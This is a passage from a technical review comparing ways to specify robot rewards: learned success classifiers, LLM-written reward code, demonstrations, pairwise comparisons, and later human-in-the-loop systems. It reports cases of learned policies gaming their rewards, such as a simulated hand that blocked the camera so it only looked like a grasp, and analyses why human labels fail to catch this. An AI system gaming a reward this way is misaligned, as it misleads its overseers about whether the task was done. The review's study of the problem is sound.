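1. A second policy, the *perturbation controller*, takes turns with the task policy. Its reward is high for unfamiliar states, so it moves the object somewhere unusual, and the task policy has to continue from there. To measure unfamiliarity, one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The prediction error is large for images unlike those seen before.
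2. A *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers. The policy and critic learn from this list.

In simulation, the hand had to slide beads along a rod, turn a valve, and reposition a loose object. Only the full system solved all three tasks. The researchers also tested the valve and bead tasks on a real hand, without the autoencoder. The policies succeeded from nearly every starting position, while VICE without the perturbation controller failed from most of them. One task took about 5 hours of training and the other about 17, but the paper is inconsistent about which took longer.

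Removing the resets therefore required another policy, another reward, and a choice of how to weight novelty against success. The settings were also unusually forgiving. The valve was fixed in place, the beads couldn't leave their rod, and the simulated object stayed inside a 30 cm square. A person would still have to pick up a mug that fell off a table. *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language account of the project, acknowledges that the system is largely limited to a small workspace and fairly simple tasks.

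In the table above, the hand-written reward also failed when the learner had images and no resets, so the need for resets is not specific to learned rewards.

### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a reward. The best-known system, Eureka, gives a language model a simulator's source code and a task description. The model writes several reward functions, Eureka trains a policy with each, and the model uses a summary of the results to write better ones. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

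The search replaces an engineer's time with computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like Eureka need many full reinforcement learning runs. By default, Eureka tries 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds, which takes 80 training runs. If each run lasted 90 minutes, as the real mug experiment did, all 80 would take 120 hours on a robot, so the search is practical only in simulation.

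Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, try to make the search waste less of what it learns. Their language model writes small reward modules, each for one aspect of the task, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ(s, a)

The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's reward tracked performance in earlier training. After each round, the system keeps modules from the successful candidates. If every candidate falls too far below the best result so far, it returns to the previous set of modules. An engineer can still inspect the reward by reading each module and its weight.

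Liu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, with about 80 training runs per task. Seven of these tasks have a scale on which the sparse reward scores 0 and a human-written reward scores 1. The generated rewards averaged 3.3 on this scale, well above the human-written rewards. But a single task can dominate that average, because the score can become very large when the human-written reward barely improves on the sparse one. The main results include no human-written reward for the other ten tasks. Performance on stacking blocks was 0.31, which Liu and colleagues describe as modest.

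Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) got less encouraging results in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. They ran ten searches with Eureka and ten with their own system on each of five simulated tasks. For both systems, the average search did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The best of the ten searches with their own system beat the default on three of the five tasks, but each search took 40 training runs, so ten took about 400. They used a small, inexpensive language model, and stronger models may be more reliable. When Liu and colleagues replaced their 2026 model with the older GPT-4o, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of the original.

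### What generated code still needs

A hand-written reward needs a way to measure the environment as well as a formula. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a branch of reinforcement learning, notes that reward code requires a symbolic representation of the environment, meaning named objects with properties such as position. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives the language model the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, along with the success condition that the object be within 0.07 units of its target. On a real table, someone would still have to build the system that measures these positions.

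Most of these methods also need a *fitness function*, a separate measure of how well each trained policy does the task. It could be the share of attempts that leave the mug within 3 cm of the goal. In that case a person has already defined success, and the language model only turns the definition into a shaped reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls remove this requirement by having language models write the measures too. Three generated programs each rank the candidates, and a majority vote picks the winner. But the researchers picked the best of their ten runs using measures they had written themselves. Without those measures, a user couldn't tell a good run from a below-average one as reliably.

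Generated code therefore greatly reduces the work of writing a reward for tasks that already have a good simulator and a clear measure of success. It may also avoid the sensing problem if a policy trained in simulation works on the real robot, because the reward then only has to run in the simulator. *Weights or Skills?* describes a system in which a language model designed the training environments, and the resulting parkour skills transferred to a real robot. Gupta and colleagues object that simulations never match the real world exactly, and that building one for every new task can be prohibitively expensive. For a task without a simulator, a language model saves little work, because writing the formula was only a small part of it.

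### Which tasks suit which reward?

The evidence favours a written reward when a simulator or an inexpensive sensor already measures success, as in opening a drawer by a set distance or turning a valve to a set angle. In the most direct test, the written reward needed less experience than VICE. The engineer can also change the goal in seconds, and a language model may be able to supply the shaping. A written reward is also better when the tolerance is finer than the camera can show.

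The case for a learned reward is stronger when the robot trains on a real table, a camera is the only sensor, and a person can recognise success at a glance. Draping a cloth is the best example. VICE-RAQ learned the task with 130 labels, but it was not compared with a serious hand-written reward, so it is unclear how much effort writing one would have taken.

The mug falls between these cases. With a camera system that tracks the mug and coaster, the reward would be one line of code, and the robot could reuse the tracker for any other target on the table. The classifier took 105 labels and works for one goal. Labeling is probably less work than building the tracker for a single task, but probably more for dozens of similar tasks. Singh and colleagues didn't measure how long an engineer would need to build a tracker, so we don't know how many tasks would make it worthwhile.

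## How do outcome labels compare with demonstrations and with pairwise comparisons?

A person who can't write a reward function can label finished states, but they can also steer the arm through the push themselves or watch two attempts and say which was better. Both methods provide information that a label on a final image doesn't.

### What does each kind of supervision convey?

Suppose the person steers the arm behind the mug and pushes it onto the coaster in 20 steps. The recorded demonstration contains 20 states and 20 actions, while a photograph of the result contains one state and no actions. A pairwise comparison may be between two failures.

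Each answer can be treated as a constraint on the reward. Let f(τ) be a list of numbers that summarises a trajectory τ, and let the reward for the whole trajectory be w · f(τ), where the weights w are unknown. If the demonstration τ* is the best possible, then

w · f(τ*) ≥ w · f(τ) for every other τ with the same starting state

A single demonstration rules out many reward weights at once, provided that the demonstrator acted optimally. A comparison gives only one inequality on the weights, but its two trajectories may start in different states. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons of this kind can narrow down the weights more than optimal demonstrations can. However, the result assumes that people can answer an unlimited number of comparisons, and even 100 trajectories make 4,950 pairs.

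Some of the extra information is also useless for training. For example, comparisons across starting states, unlike demonstrations, can reveal a potential-based bonus. But such a bonus shifts every return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the best policy.

Yes-or-no labels also imply pairwise comparisons. If 25 attempts get 10 "yes" and 15 "no" answers, each success ranks above each failure, which orders 150 of the 300 possible pairs. Attempts with the same label can't be ranked against each other, so 25 "no" answers provide no comparisons.

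### VICE as imitation of the final state

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual formulation, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability that the environment responds to the actions as it does in that trajectory. If actions have predictable results, a trajectory with a total reward of −2 is e³, or about 20, times as probable as one with −5. Training picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

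Raising every trajectory's reward by the same amount does not change the trajectories' probabilities, because they must sum to one. The method therefore requires working out what else the current reward would lead a learner to do, which can take a full round of reinforcement learning after every change to the reward.

Adversarial methods avoid this by training the policy and a discriminator together. In GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the policy learns to visit each state and action as often as the expert did, guided by the discriminator's output, which shows where the two still differ. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that GAIL doesn't recover a reward function, so it isn't fully a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Fu, Luo and Levine's method does recover one. VICE uses that method's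 discriminator and reward, and changes only the positive examples.

| Method | Positive examples | Behaviour that earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Every state and action in the demonstrations | Acting as the demonstrator did throughout |
| State-only imitation | Every state in the demonstrations | Passing through the demonstrator's states |
| VICE | States and actions at which the task is done | Reaching a finished state |
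| Off-policy VICE | States in which the task is done, with actions from the policy | Reaching a finished state |

*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) describes the state-only method, which suits recordings without actions.

If the mug reaches the coaster at step 16 of the 20-step demonstration, the last five steps are successes. VICE would use those five as positives, while an imitation method would use all 20. The other 15 show the arm moving behind the mug and pushing it, so the imitation learner earns reward for those movements as well as for the result. Eysenbach and colleagues also link the two methods, writing that adversarial imitation amounts to repeatedly training a success classifier.

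### The case for showing only the result

The most practical argument for outcome labels is that demonstrations are hard to give. Singh and colleagues note that a person often has to move the robot's arm by hand or operate it remotely, which takes practice. A person can give an example of a successful outcome without controlling the robot, for instance by putting a mug on a coaster and photographing it.

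A learner given only results can also find a better method than the person's. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes a weakness of GAIL here, which is that it produces a suboptimal policy if the demonstrations are suboptimal. Suppose the demonstrator takes a detour of 10 steps on the way to the mug. A policy that matches the states the demonstrator visits will take the detour too. Under a log-probability reward, 10 extra steps at p = 0.01 lower the total reward by 46 points, which favors going straight to the mug. VICE still imitates the user's end states, though, so it can pick up habits about where things go, as in the earlier example of the two shelves.

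A person can also recognise results that they can't produce with the robot's body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very inhuman shape. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the user may have two arms where the robot has one, and could find examples of success on the internet. For the cloth task, a person could drape the cloth with both hands, photograph it, and let the robot work out a one-handed method.

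### The case for demonstrating the task

Unlike that photograph, a demonstration on the robot itself proves that a one-handed method exists. It also includes the states that lead to success.

Demonstrations help most at the start of training. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 20 steps. The 6,200 steps of the mug run would allow 310 attempts, with a 27% chance of at least one success. One good demonstration supplies a success immediately. In the simulated tests of success visitation matching without a starting policy, 200 demonstrations supplied the initial successes.

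Demonstrations also convey constraints on the way to the goal. A robot can swing the mug past someone's face or slide it gently across the table and end with the same final image. A spill from a full mug may show in that image, but a near miss won't. Fu and colleagues recommend their ALL objective for conditions that must hold throughout, such as a car never colliding, and learning such a condition from data requires full demonstrations. Even with full demonstrations, the learner can't distinguish a constraint from a habit. If the demonstrator always approaches from the left, the learner can't determine whether the right side is dangerous or just less convenient.

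The experiments so far don't show which argument matters more. Singh and colleagues did not test an imitation learner on their robot. RCE beat three imitation methods in simulation, but success examples alone specified the task, so the result is weak evidence of how those methods would do with full demonstrations. Many newer robot systems combine the two approaches, starting from a few demonstrations and then using a classifier as the reward.

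### One goal image or many success examples?

A goal image also shows a result without a method, but it specifies only one state. Singh and colleagues chose the bookshelf task to illustrate this difference, since its success photographs show the book in either of two slots.

Suppose the two slots are 30 cm apart, and the program can measure how far the book is from its place in each photograph. If the only photograph shows the book in the left slot and the reward is minus the squared distance in centimetres, a book in the right slot scores −900, the same as a book lying in front of the shelf 30 cm from the left slot. The robot therefore has to carry the book to the left slot wherever the book starts.

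Adding a photograph of the right slot and averaging the two rewards makes things worse. A book in either slot now scores −450, the average of 0 and −900. A book halfway between them is 15 cm from each and scores −225, so the reward is highest where other books may already be standing. The reward has to treat the photographs as alternatives, which a classifier can do by giving a high score to both slots and a low score to the space between.

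VICE-RAQ's robot usually chose the nearer slot. Singh and colleagues write that a robot with a goal image would always have used the same slot. That seems right, but they didn't train such a robot. Their examples also give the classifier no evidence that a third slot would be acceptable. It would get that evidence only if a query happened to show the book there.

Goal images have the clear advantage that a *goal-conditioned* policy, which takes the goal as an input, can train on many goals and then pursue one shown in a new photograph without learning a new reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that learning from success examples reduces to a goal-conditioned problem when the user supplies just one example.

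### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons alone. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and chose the better one, called a tie, or said that they couldn't tell. A neural network learned a reward for each step, and the model predicted the person's choice from the total rewards R₁ and R₂ of the two clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

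If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to 0.84. They trained the network with the same cross-entropy loss as a success classifier, and asked people to compare pairs for which several copies of the network gave different predictions.

Adding 100 to the total rewards of both behaviors in a pair wouldn't change the model's prediction of which one a person prefers. Comparisons therefore determine only differences in reward, and the model has no score at which the task counts as done. A success classifier has one, at least in principle, because it outputs a probability of success.

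On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons and 50 million steps per game. On Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run. The researchers also trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward. For example, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour of training.

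Pairwise comparisons don't prevent a learner from exploiting its learned reward. When people made all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. As with success classifiers, the fix was to keep collecting feedback on the learner's current behavior.

### Are 75 answers really cheaper than 700?

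Singh and colleagues used 50 to 75 queries and tens of thousands of steps, which they contrast with the "about one thousand" queries and tens of millions of steps that Christiano and colleagues used. The two projects differed in almost everything besides the type of label, so the more than tenfold difference in queries can't be attributed to outcome labels alone.

Including the 80 success photographs, the real-robot tasks took 105 to 155 labels each, against 700 comparisons for the simulated robots. The difference in working time may be smaller still. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 took between 35 and 58 minutes. Zhu and colleagues needed almost an hour to collect 200 success images, and at that pace 80 would take 24 minutes. Another 75 answers at 4 seconds each would add 5 minutes, for a total of 29. This rough estimate, drawn from different tasks, suggests that the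 comparisons took about twice as long.

Most of the difference in steps probably comes from the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods because these cope well with a reward that keeps changing. Singh and colleagues used soft actor-critic and recomputed the rewards of stored experience, which could also be done with a reward learned from comparisons. The large number of steps also makes comparisons appear to need less feedback when it is measured as a share of the learner's interactions. Christiano and colleagues report in their conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of these interactions, while people labelled 0.2% to 0.4% of the states in the 2019 robot runs.

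The tasks differed too. Most of the simulated robots had to move well rather than reach a final arrangement. A picture of the one-legged robot standing upright looks the same before and after a backflip, so labels on single images could not have taught it to do one. The mug task used a real camera and a real table, which added difficulties that the simulated tasks didn't have. Determining which kind of feedback takes less human effort would require training the same robot on the same task with both.

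It is also unclear whether people find outcome labels or comparisons easier to give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* says that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues did find them easier, especially for robot movement. But they were comparing them with numerical scores, and "is the mug on the coaster?" is much easier to answer than "how good is this gait from 1 to 10?" Singh and colleagues argue that comparing attempts is often harder than judging success, especially early in training, when all the attempts may be equally bad.

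### How much does one answer convey?

This last argument can be made precise by measuring how much an answer reveals about which attempts succeeded. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, a yes-or-no label on a random attempt conveys

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

For the comparisons in the table below, two attempts are drawn at random and the person cares only about success. When both attempts succeed or both fail, the person presses the tie button if there is one and otherwise has to guess.

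| Success rate | Yes-or-no label | Comparison with a tie button | Comparison without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, both attempts fail in 98% of pairs. A person forced to choose between two failures picks at random, so it takes about 50 comparisons to convey one bit. Allowing ties avoids this waste, but the person still has to watch two attempts per comparison, and labeling each attempt separately would convey slightly more information.

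Comparisons tell the learner more than yes-or-no labels when the person can see degrees of failure. If one push leaves the mug 5 cm from the coaster and another misses the mug, a comparison records that the first was better, while yes-or-no labels record two failures. The results of Christiano and colleagues suggest that this matters. They took a quarter of the comparisons for their simulated robots from an untrained policy, and the robots still learned. In the driving game Enduro, random exploration seldom gets past another car, but people tended to prefer any progress towards passing one. The learner ended up doing better with these comparisons than the same kind of algorithm did with the game's true score. Early comparisons are therefore uninformative if the arm never touches the mug, but much less so if it sometimes moves the mug closer to the coaster.

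Yes-or-no labels provide little information once nearly every attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 99%, a label on a random attempt is as uninformative as at 1%. RAQ's rule of querying the highest-scoring state makes this worse late in training, because that state is then the most likely to get another "yes". A pairwise comparison can still distinguish a smoothly draped cloth from a slightly smoother one. The person could instead raise the standard for "yes", but this would contradict their earlier labels.

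A third option is to allow more than two answers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes ratings such as "good", "okay" and "bad", and reports that graded comparisons outperformed simple ones in earlier work. A label with three equally likely answers conveys up to 1.58 bits. For the cloth, "okay" could mean draped but wrinkled. This rating would distinguish a near success from a complete failure early on and from a perfect result later.

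These figures leave out the success photographs, which can each convey more than a bit or two. The mug robot's 25 answers could convey at most 25 bits, so much of its information about the goal must have come from the 80 photographs.

### Separate labels or pairs for language models

Language-model research has a like-for-like test that the robot studies lack, because researchers can split a pair of answers into one good example and one bad one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did this to compare their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves. KTO trains a model to make desirable answers more probable than they were under the original model, and undesirable answers less probable. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one experiment raised a mathematics score from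 40.0 to 53.5. When the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data, KTO's answers beat a reference set 63.1% of the time and DPO's 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. They still expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise. More recent papers mostly build on this result. *SLIME* (2026) repeats that KTO can match or exceed DPO, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as well suited to scarce or unbalanced feedback, but neither statement is based on a new head-to-head test. KTO is also directly linked to success classifiers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO, applied to a yes-or-no classifier, becomes a variant of logistic regression that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets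 right with confidence.

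## Why do newer robot systems succeed with a classifier trained once?

The naive classifier of 2019, which stayed fixed while the robot learned, scored 0% on all three real-robot tasks. Since 2024, several robot systems have used a similar reward. Researchers train a classifier for one task, freeze it and let the robot learn from its output, and some report success rates at or near 100%. These systems differ from the 2019 baseline in many ways, and the experiments test only some of those differences separately.

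### The recipe

The software package *SERL* offers VICE as a remedy for classifier exploitation, but its experiments with learned rewards used an ordinary binary classifier. A robot arm learned to press a cable into a tight clip in 31 minutes. It also learned to carry an object between two bins in 105 minutes, with one policy for each direction. Each task started from 20 demonstrations, and the trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials.

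Luo, Xu and colleagues built a successor called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

1. The researchers choose the cameras, usually on the robot's wrist, crop the images to the relevant area and shrink them to 128 by 128 pixels.
2. A person steers the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. About ten passes give roughly 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames, which takes around five minutes.
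3. The classifier trains on these frames. If it makes false positives or false negatives, the person may collect more frames to correct them.
4. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a separate buffer.
5. The robot practises. It earns 1 when the classifier judges the task complete and 0 otherwise. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstration buffer and half from the robot's own experience.
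6. The person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. These corrections go into both buffers, and they become rarer as the policy improves.

The reward isn't entirely learned, because tasks that involve grasping also carry a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper.

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies this way, for jobs such as inserting a computer memory stick, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. Each succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt took 6. Longer training doesn't explain the contrast with 2019, since the policy for installing a solid-state drive used 21,000 steps and the 2019 runs used between 6,200 and 25,000.

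### Two later versions

*PAKT* uses the same method with more labels. For each of four insertion tasks, the operator steers the robot and holds down a button whenever the part is correctly in place. Frames recorded while the button is down become positives and all others become negatives, which gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. If the frames were recorded at ten per second, the rate at which the policy acts, each task would need about seven and a half minutes of recording.

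The classifier passes the wrist-camera images through a ResNet-10, an image network that has learned general visual features from the ImageNet photo collection. This network stays frozen, and only a small network on top of it learns the task. The reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

These label counts aren't comparable with the 105 to 155 labels that VICE-RAQ needed. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 4,500 of them give much less information than 4,500 separate answers. They also take less effort to collect, since one button press labels a whole stretch of video.

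In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen classifier without a person supervising the practice. They train a general robot model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on 100 demonstrations per task. They then record 120 attempts at each task on a real robot. The robot model practices further in a *learned simulator*, a video model that predicts what the cameras would show after each action.

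The labels for the classifier come from the recorded attempts. In a successful attempt, every frame from the first annotated success onward is labeled positive. Earlier frames are labeled negative, as is every frame of a failed attempt. One annotation can therefore label hundreds of frames, but some of those labels will be wrong if the success doesn't last. For example, if the robot stands a bottle upright and it falls over two seconds later, the frames of the fallen bottle are still labeled positive.

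| System | Labelled data per task | Demonstrations per task | Corrections during training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SERL* | | 20 | No | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues | About 1,200 frames | 20–30 | On most tasks | 100% |
| *PAKT* | About 4,500 frames | 20 | Yes | 98–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Frames from 120 attempts | 100 | No | 56% on average |

The last row is an average over six real tasks, on which the starting policy succeeded 39% of the time.

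*PAKT* also provides a useful check on HIL-SERL, because researchers at a different organisation, NVIDIA, ran it as their baseline. HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. On the memory stick task, it averaged 88% over five seeds, and replacing only the low-level motion controller raised the average to 99%, so the reward classifier probably wasn't what limited the baseline. The paper doesn't state whether a person or the classifier counted these successes. If the classifier did, any attempts in which the robot fooled it would be counted as successes.

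### Demonstrations and corrections

The most informative experiment is an *ablation*, which removes part of a system to see what that part contributed. Luo and colleagues removed the human help on three tasks.

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stick | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

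Without human help, the newer system scores 0% on every task, as the naive classifier did in 2019. Any improvements in the newer classifiers weren't enough for a robot that had to learn from scratch.

The table doesn't show why those runs failed. The robot may have exploited the classifier, or it may never have received any reward. The second explanation seems more likely, because a robot moving at random will almost never push a memory stick into its slot. In that case, even a perfect sparse reward could have produced the same 0% success rate. The reward collected during the failed runs would distinguish the two explanations, since exploitation would make it rise while the success rate stayed at zero.

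Human help may also make the classifier more reliable by keeping the robot near positions covered by the classifier's training data. For the memory stick, Luo and colleagues mapped the gripper's positions over the course of training. The positions gradually formed a funnel from the starting area to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. A person had steered through the same region to collect the classifier's training frames, so the policy probably spent most of its time in states that the classifier could judge. This explanation is plausible, but the maps don't show where the classifier was wrong.

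A correction makes the right behavior easier for the robot to find, but it can't remove a false positive the robot has already found. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for resting the memory stick on top of the slot. The operator can take over and show it the full insertion, which also gets a 1, but the earlier experience keeps its false reward. In RAQ, a "no" from the person would have lowered the reward for resting the stick there.

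The amount of correction doesn't seem critical either. When the *PAKT* operator guided the arm by hand instead of using a SpaceMouse, with the same controller, a cumulative measure of intervention fell by 34% to 64% and success rates hardly changed. The comparison involved only one trained operator, and it didn't test removing corrections entirely.

The robots did more than copy the person, however, because the classifier's reward added something that the human data alone did not. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained an imitation learner with the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of corrections, but no reward. Its average success rate was 49.7%, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. That average includes two tasks on which the imitation learner had only demonstrations.

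These results do little to weaken the case for VICE-RAQ, because it started without demonstrations and none of the newer experiments shows a classifier trained once working under that condition.

### Better features or better negatives?

A pretrained image network could help because it already responds to edges, shapes and textures, so the classifier has less to learn from a few minutes of video. None of these ablations replaces the classifier's image network, so they don't test this explanation. Good features are not enough on their own. Robometer is a far larger pretrained model, but in the *CriticHack* experiments a policy trained on its scores opened the wrong drawer more often.

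That drawer experiment also shows the limits of staying close to familiar states. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer at times, so the robot could find the false positive without leaving familiar states. The memory-stick task has a similar problem, because the robot can push the stick into the wrong slot. *PAKT* deliberately includes images of this mistake among the negatives, along with images of partly inserted and crooked parts. It reports that such examples reduce false positives, as one would expect, but doesn't compare the results with a classifier trained without them.

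In Zhou and colleagues' system, many of the negative examples come from the policy's own failed attempts. This resembles one round of VICE, except that the annotations prevent the policy's successes from being counted as failures. If the policy later develops a new kind of mistake, the frozen classifier will not have been trained on any examples of it.

HIL-SERL's classifier may also have been corrected more than "trained once" suggests. The extra frames in step 3 correct it much as RAQ's queries do, except that a person rather than an algorithm finds the errors. Luo and colleagues don't report how many extra frames each task needed or which errors prompted them.

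Newer systems may also succeed because their tasks offer fewer states to exploit. In the memory-stick task, the robot starts with the stick in its gripper, the starting position varies by only a few centimetres, and an attempt lasts at most ten seconds. Singh and colleagues argued that only negative examples covering the whole state space could rule out exploitation, and a few minutes of steering the robot covers much more of a small space than of a large one. Wrist cameras may help too, because they move with the gripper and the arm is less likely to block their view. Nobody has tested either idea separately. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the starting conditions widely or test the method in unstructured surroundings.

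### How can a 97% accurate classifier be good enough?

HIL-SERL's classifier for the memory stick had an accuracy of 97%, and those for three related tasks had 95% to 97%. Even a small error rate can matter because the robot consults the classifier at every step, up to 100 times per attempt. If the classifier had a 3% chance of wrongly reporting success at each step, independently of the others, about 95% of failed 100-step attempts would earn a reward (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Inserting the memory stick would then do little to increase the robot's chance of reward.

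The robot did learn to insert the memory stick, so the errors can't be spread out like this. Luo and colleagues ran the trained policies for the memory, drive and cable one after another on a real motherboard, and the computer started up, which is a check that doesn't depend on the classifier.

Most of the errors may have been false negatives. If the evaluation set had the same mix as the training set, with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, 97% accuracy would mean 36 errors. If all 36 were missed successes, the classifier would overlook 18% of successes and never reward a failure. If all 36 were false positives, it would reward 3.6% of the failing frames. Both classifiers have the same accuracy, but the first is much safer as a reward. Errors may also cluster around the moment of completion, where a frame labelled as a failure may be only a tenth of a second from success.

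### What do thresholds and latches change?

Under the 2019 reward, log p, a robot that moves from a state with p = 0.01 to one with p = 0.2 earns 3.0 more per step, even if both states are failures and the scores differ only because of the lighting. With a threshold of 0.85, both states earn 0. The threshold therefore removes the incentive to work towards a false positive through small increases in p. It also removes any guidance log p might have given towards a real success, which is one reason these systems need demonstrations.

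A threshold doesn't help once the robot reaches a false positive that scores above it. HIL-SERL discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step on the memory-stick task. A successful insertion takes 4.8 seconds on average, or 48 steps, so a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23 at the start. If a false positive were only 20 steps away, it would be worth 0.54, and training would favor it over a successful insertion.

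None of the four papers compares a thresholded reward with log p on the same task. *SERL* gives its classifier reward as log p and doesn't mention a threshold, although it states that the experiments used no shaped rewards. If the cable task did use log p, success doesn't require a threshold.

Zhou and colleagues also *latch* the reward, which means that once the classifier detects success, the attempt counts as successful whatever the later frames show. This prevents a brief false negative from cancelling a real success, for example when the gripper passes in front of the finished work. Training ignores the frames after the first detection, so the policy can't collect more reward by staying in a state that the classifier mistakes for success.

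However, a single misclassified frame is enough to make a failed attempt count as a success. If the classifier wrongly detects success in 0.1% of failing frames, and the errors are independent, an attempt of 256 frames has a 23% chance of a false reward. EvoHIL waits for several high-scoring frames in a row, which would reduce this risk unless the mistake persists from frame to frame.

### False successes in a learned simulator

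A learned simulator adds another source of false rewards. The video model may wrongly generate an image of a closed box, which the classifier then correctly recognises as closed. Zhou and colleagues treat this as the main danger of their approach, since reinforcement learning will favour whatever actions cause such simulator errors.

The classifiers seem to have been more reliable than the learned simulator. In a reported comparison on two tasks from RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator, the reward model stayed the same and only the place where the policy practised changed. With enough practice in RoboTwin, the policy succeeded from 94.5% of random starting states on one task and 98.8% on the other, compared with 91.8% and 93.8% after practice in the learned simulator. A badly exploitable classifier would probably not have led to such high success rates.

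One of Zhou and colleagues' fixes keeps the robot's exploration closer to movements that the simulator can predict. The policy plans a short sequence of movements at a time and explores by adding random noise. Independent noise on each movement makes the arm jitter, which can make the predicted images less accurate, so they apply the same random shift to the whole sequence. On RoboTwin's bottle-adjusting task, success from random starts rose from 70.7% to 91.8% with shared noise, but only to 74.2% with independent noise. This fits the idea that a frozen reward works best near familiar states, although smoother exploration may have helped the policy learn for other reasons.

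Errors also build up as the simulator predicts further ahead. The researchers trained a robot to pack a phone in a box, which takes about 700 steps in four stages. When the simulator generated the whole task, objects drifted or disappeared, and the predicted completion rates for the later stages were too high. They therefore started practice attempts from real recorded images at the beginning of each stage and used a separate classifier for each stage.

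The real robot packed the phone in 15 of 20 attempts after practice divided equally among the stages. It succeeded in 6 before this training, and in 11 when practice always started from the beginning with the same four classifiers. The difference between 11 and 15 could easily be chance. Starting from real images was not enough on its own. When the researchers allocated practice according to how often the robot normally reached each stage, it succeeded in only 4 of 20 attempts, because it usually failed to close the lid.

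## How far can the judge of success be trusted, whether a person or a model?

Most of the classifiers so far learned from people's labels, so they could also learn people's mistakes. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, average out over enough labels, but systematic errors don't, because the same situation misleads nearly everyone who looks at it. An agent that reaches such a situation can collect reward without doing the task.

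### Errors that extra votes can't remove

Majority voting moves the label towards the common opinion, so it makes errors more likely when most people misjudge an image. Suppose the mug stands just behind the coaster but appears to be on it from the camera's angle. If 90% of people would answer yes, a single labeller is wrong 90% of the time, the majority of three labellers is wrong 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972), and the majority of five is wrong 99% of the time.

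In 2017, when OpenAI announced the work of Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons, it described a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. This required no knowledge of the people judging it, because training favoured whatever they approved of. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

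Outcome queries have the same weakness. RAQ corrects a false positive by showing it to a person, who answers no. If the picture misleads the person too, they answer yes and confirm the error. Since each "no" removes a false positive that people can recognise, the ones they can't recognise make up a growing share of those that remain.

### What the picture leaves out

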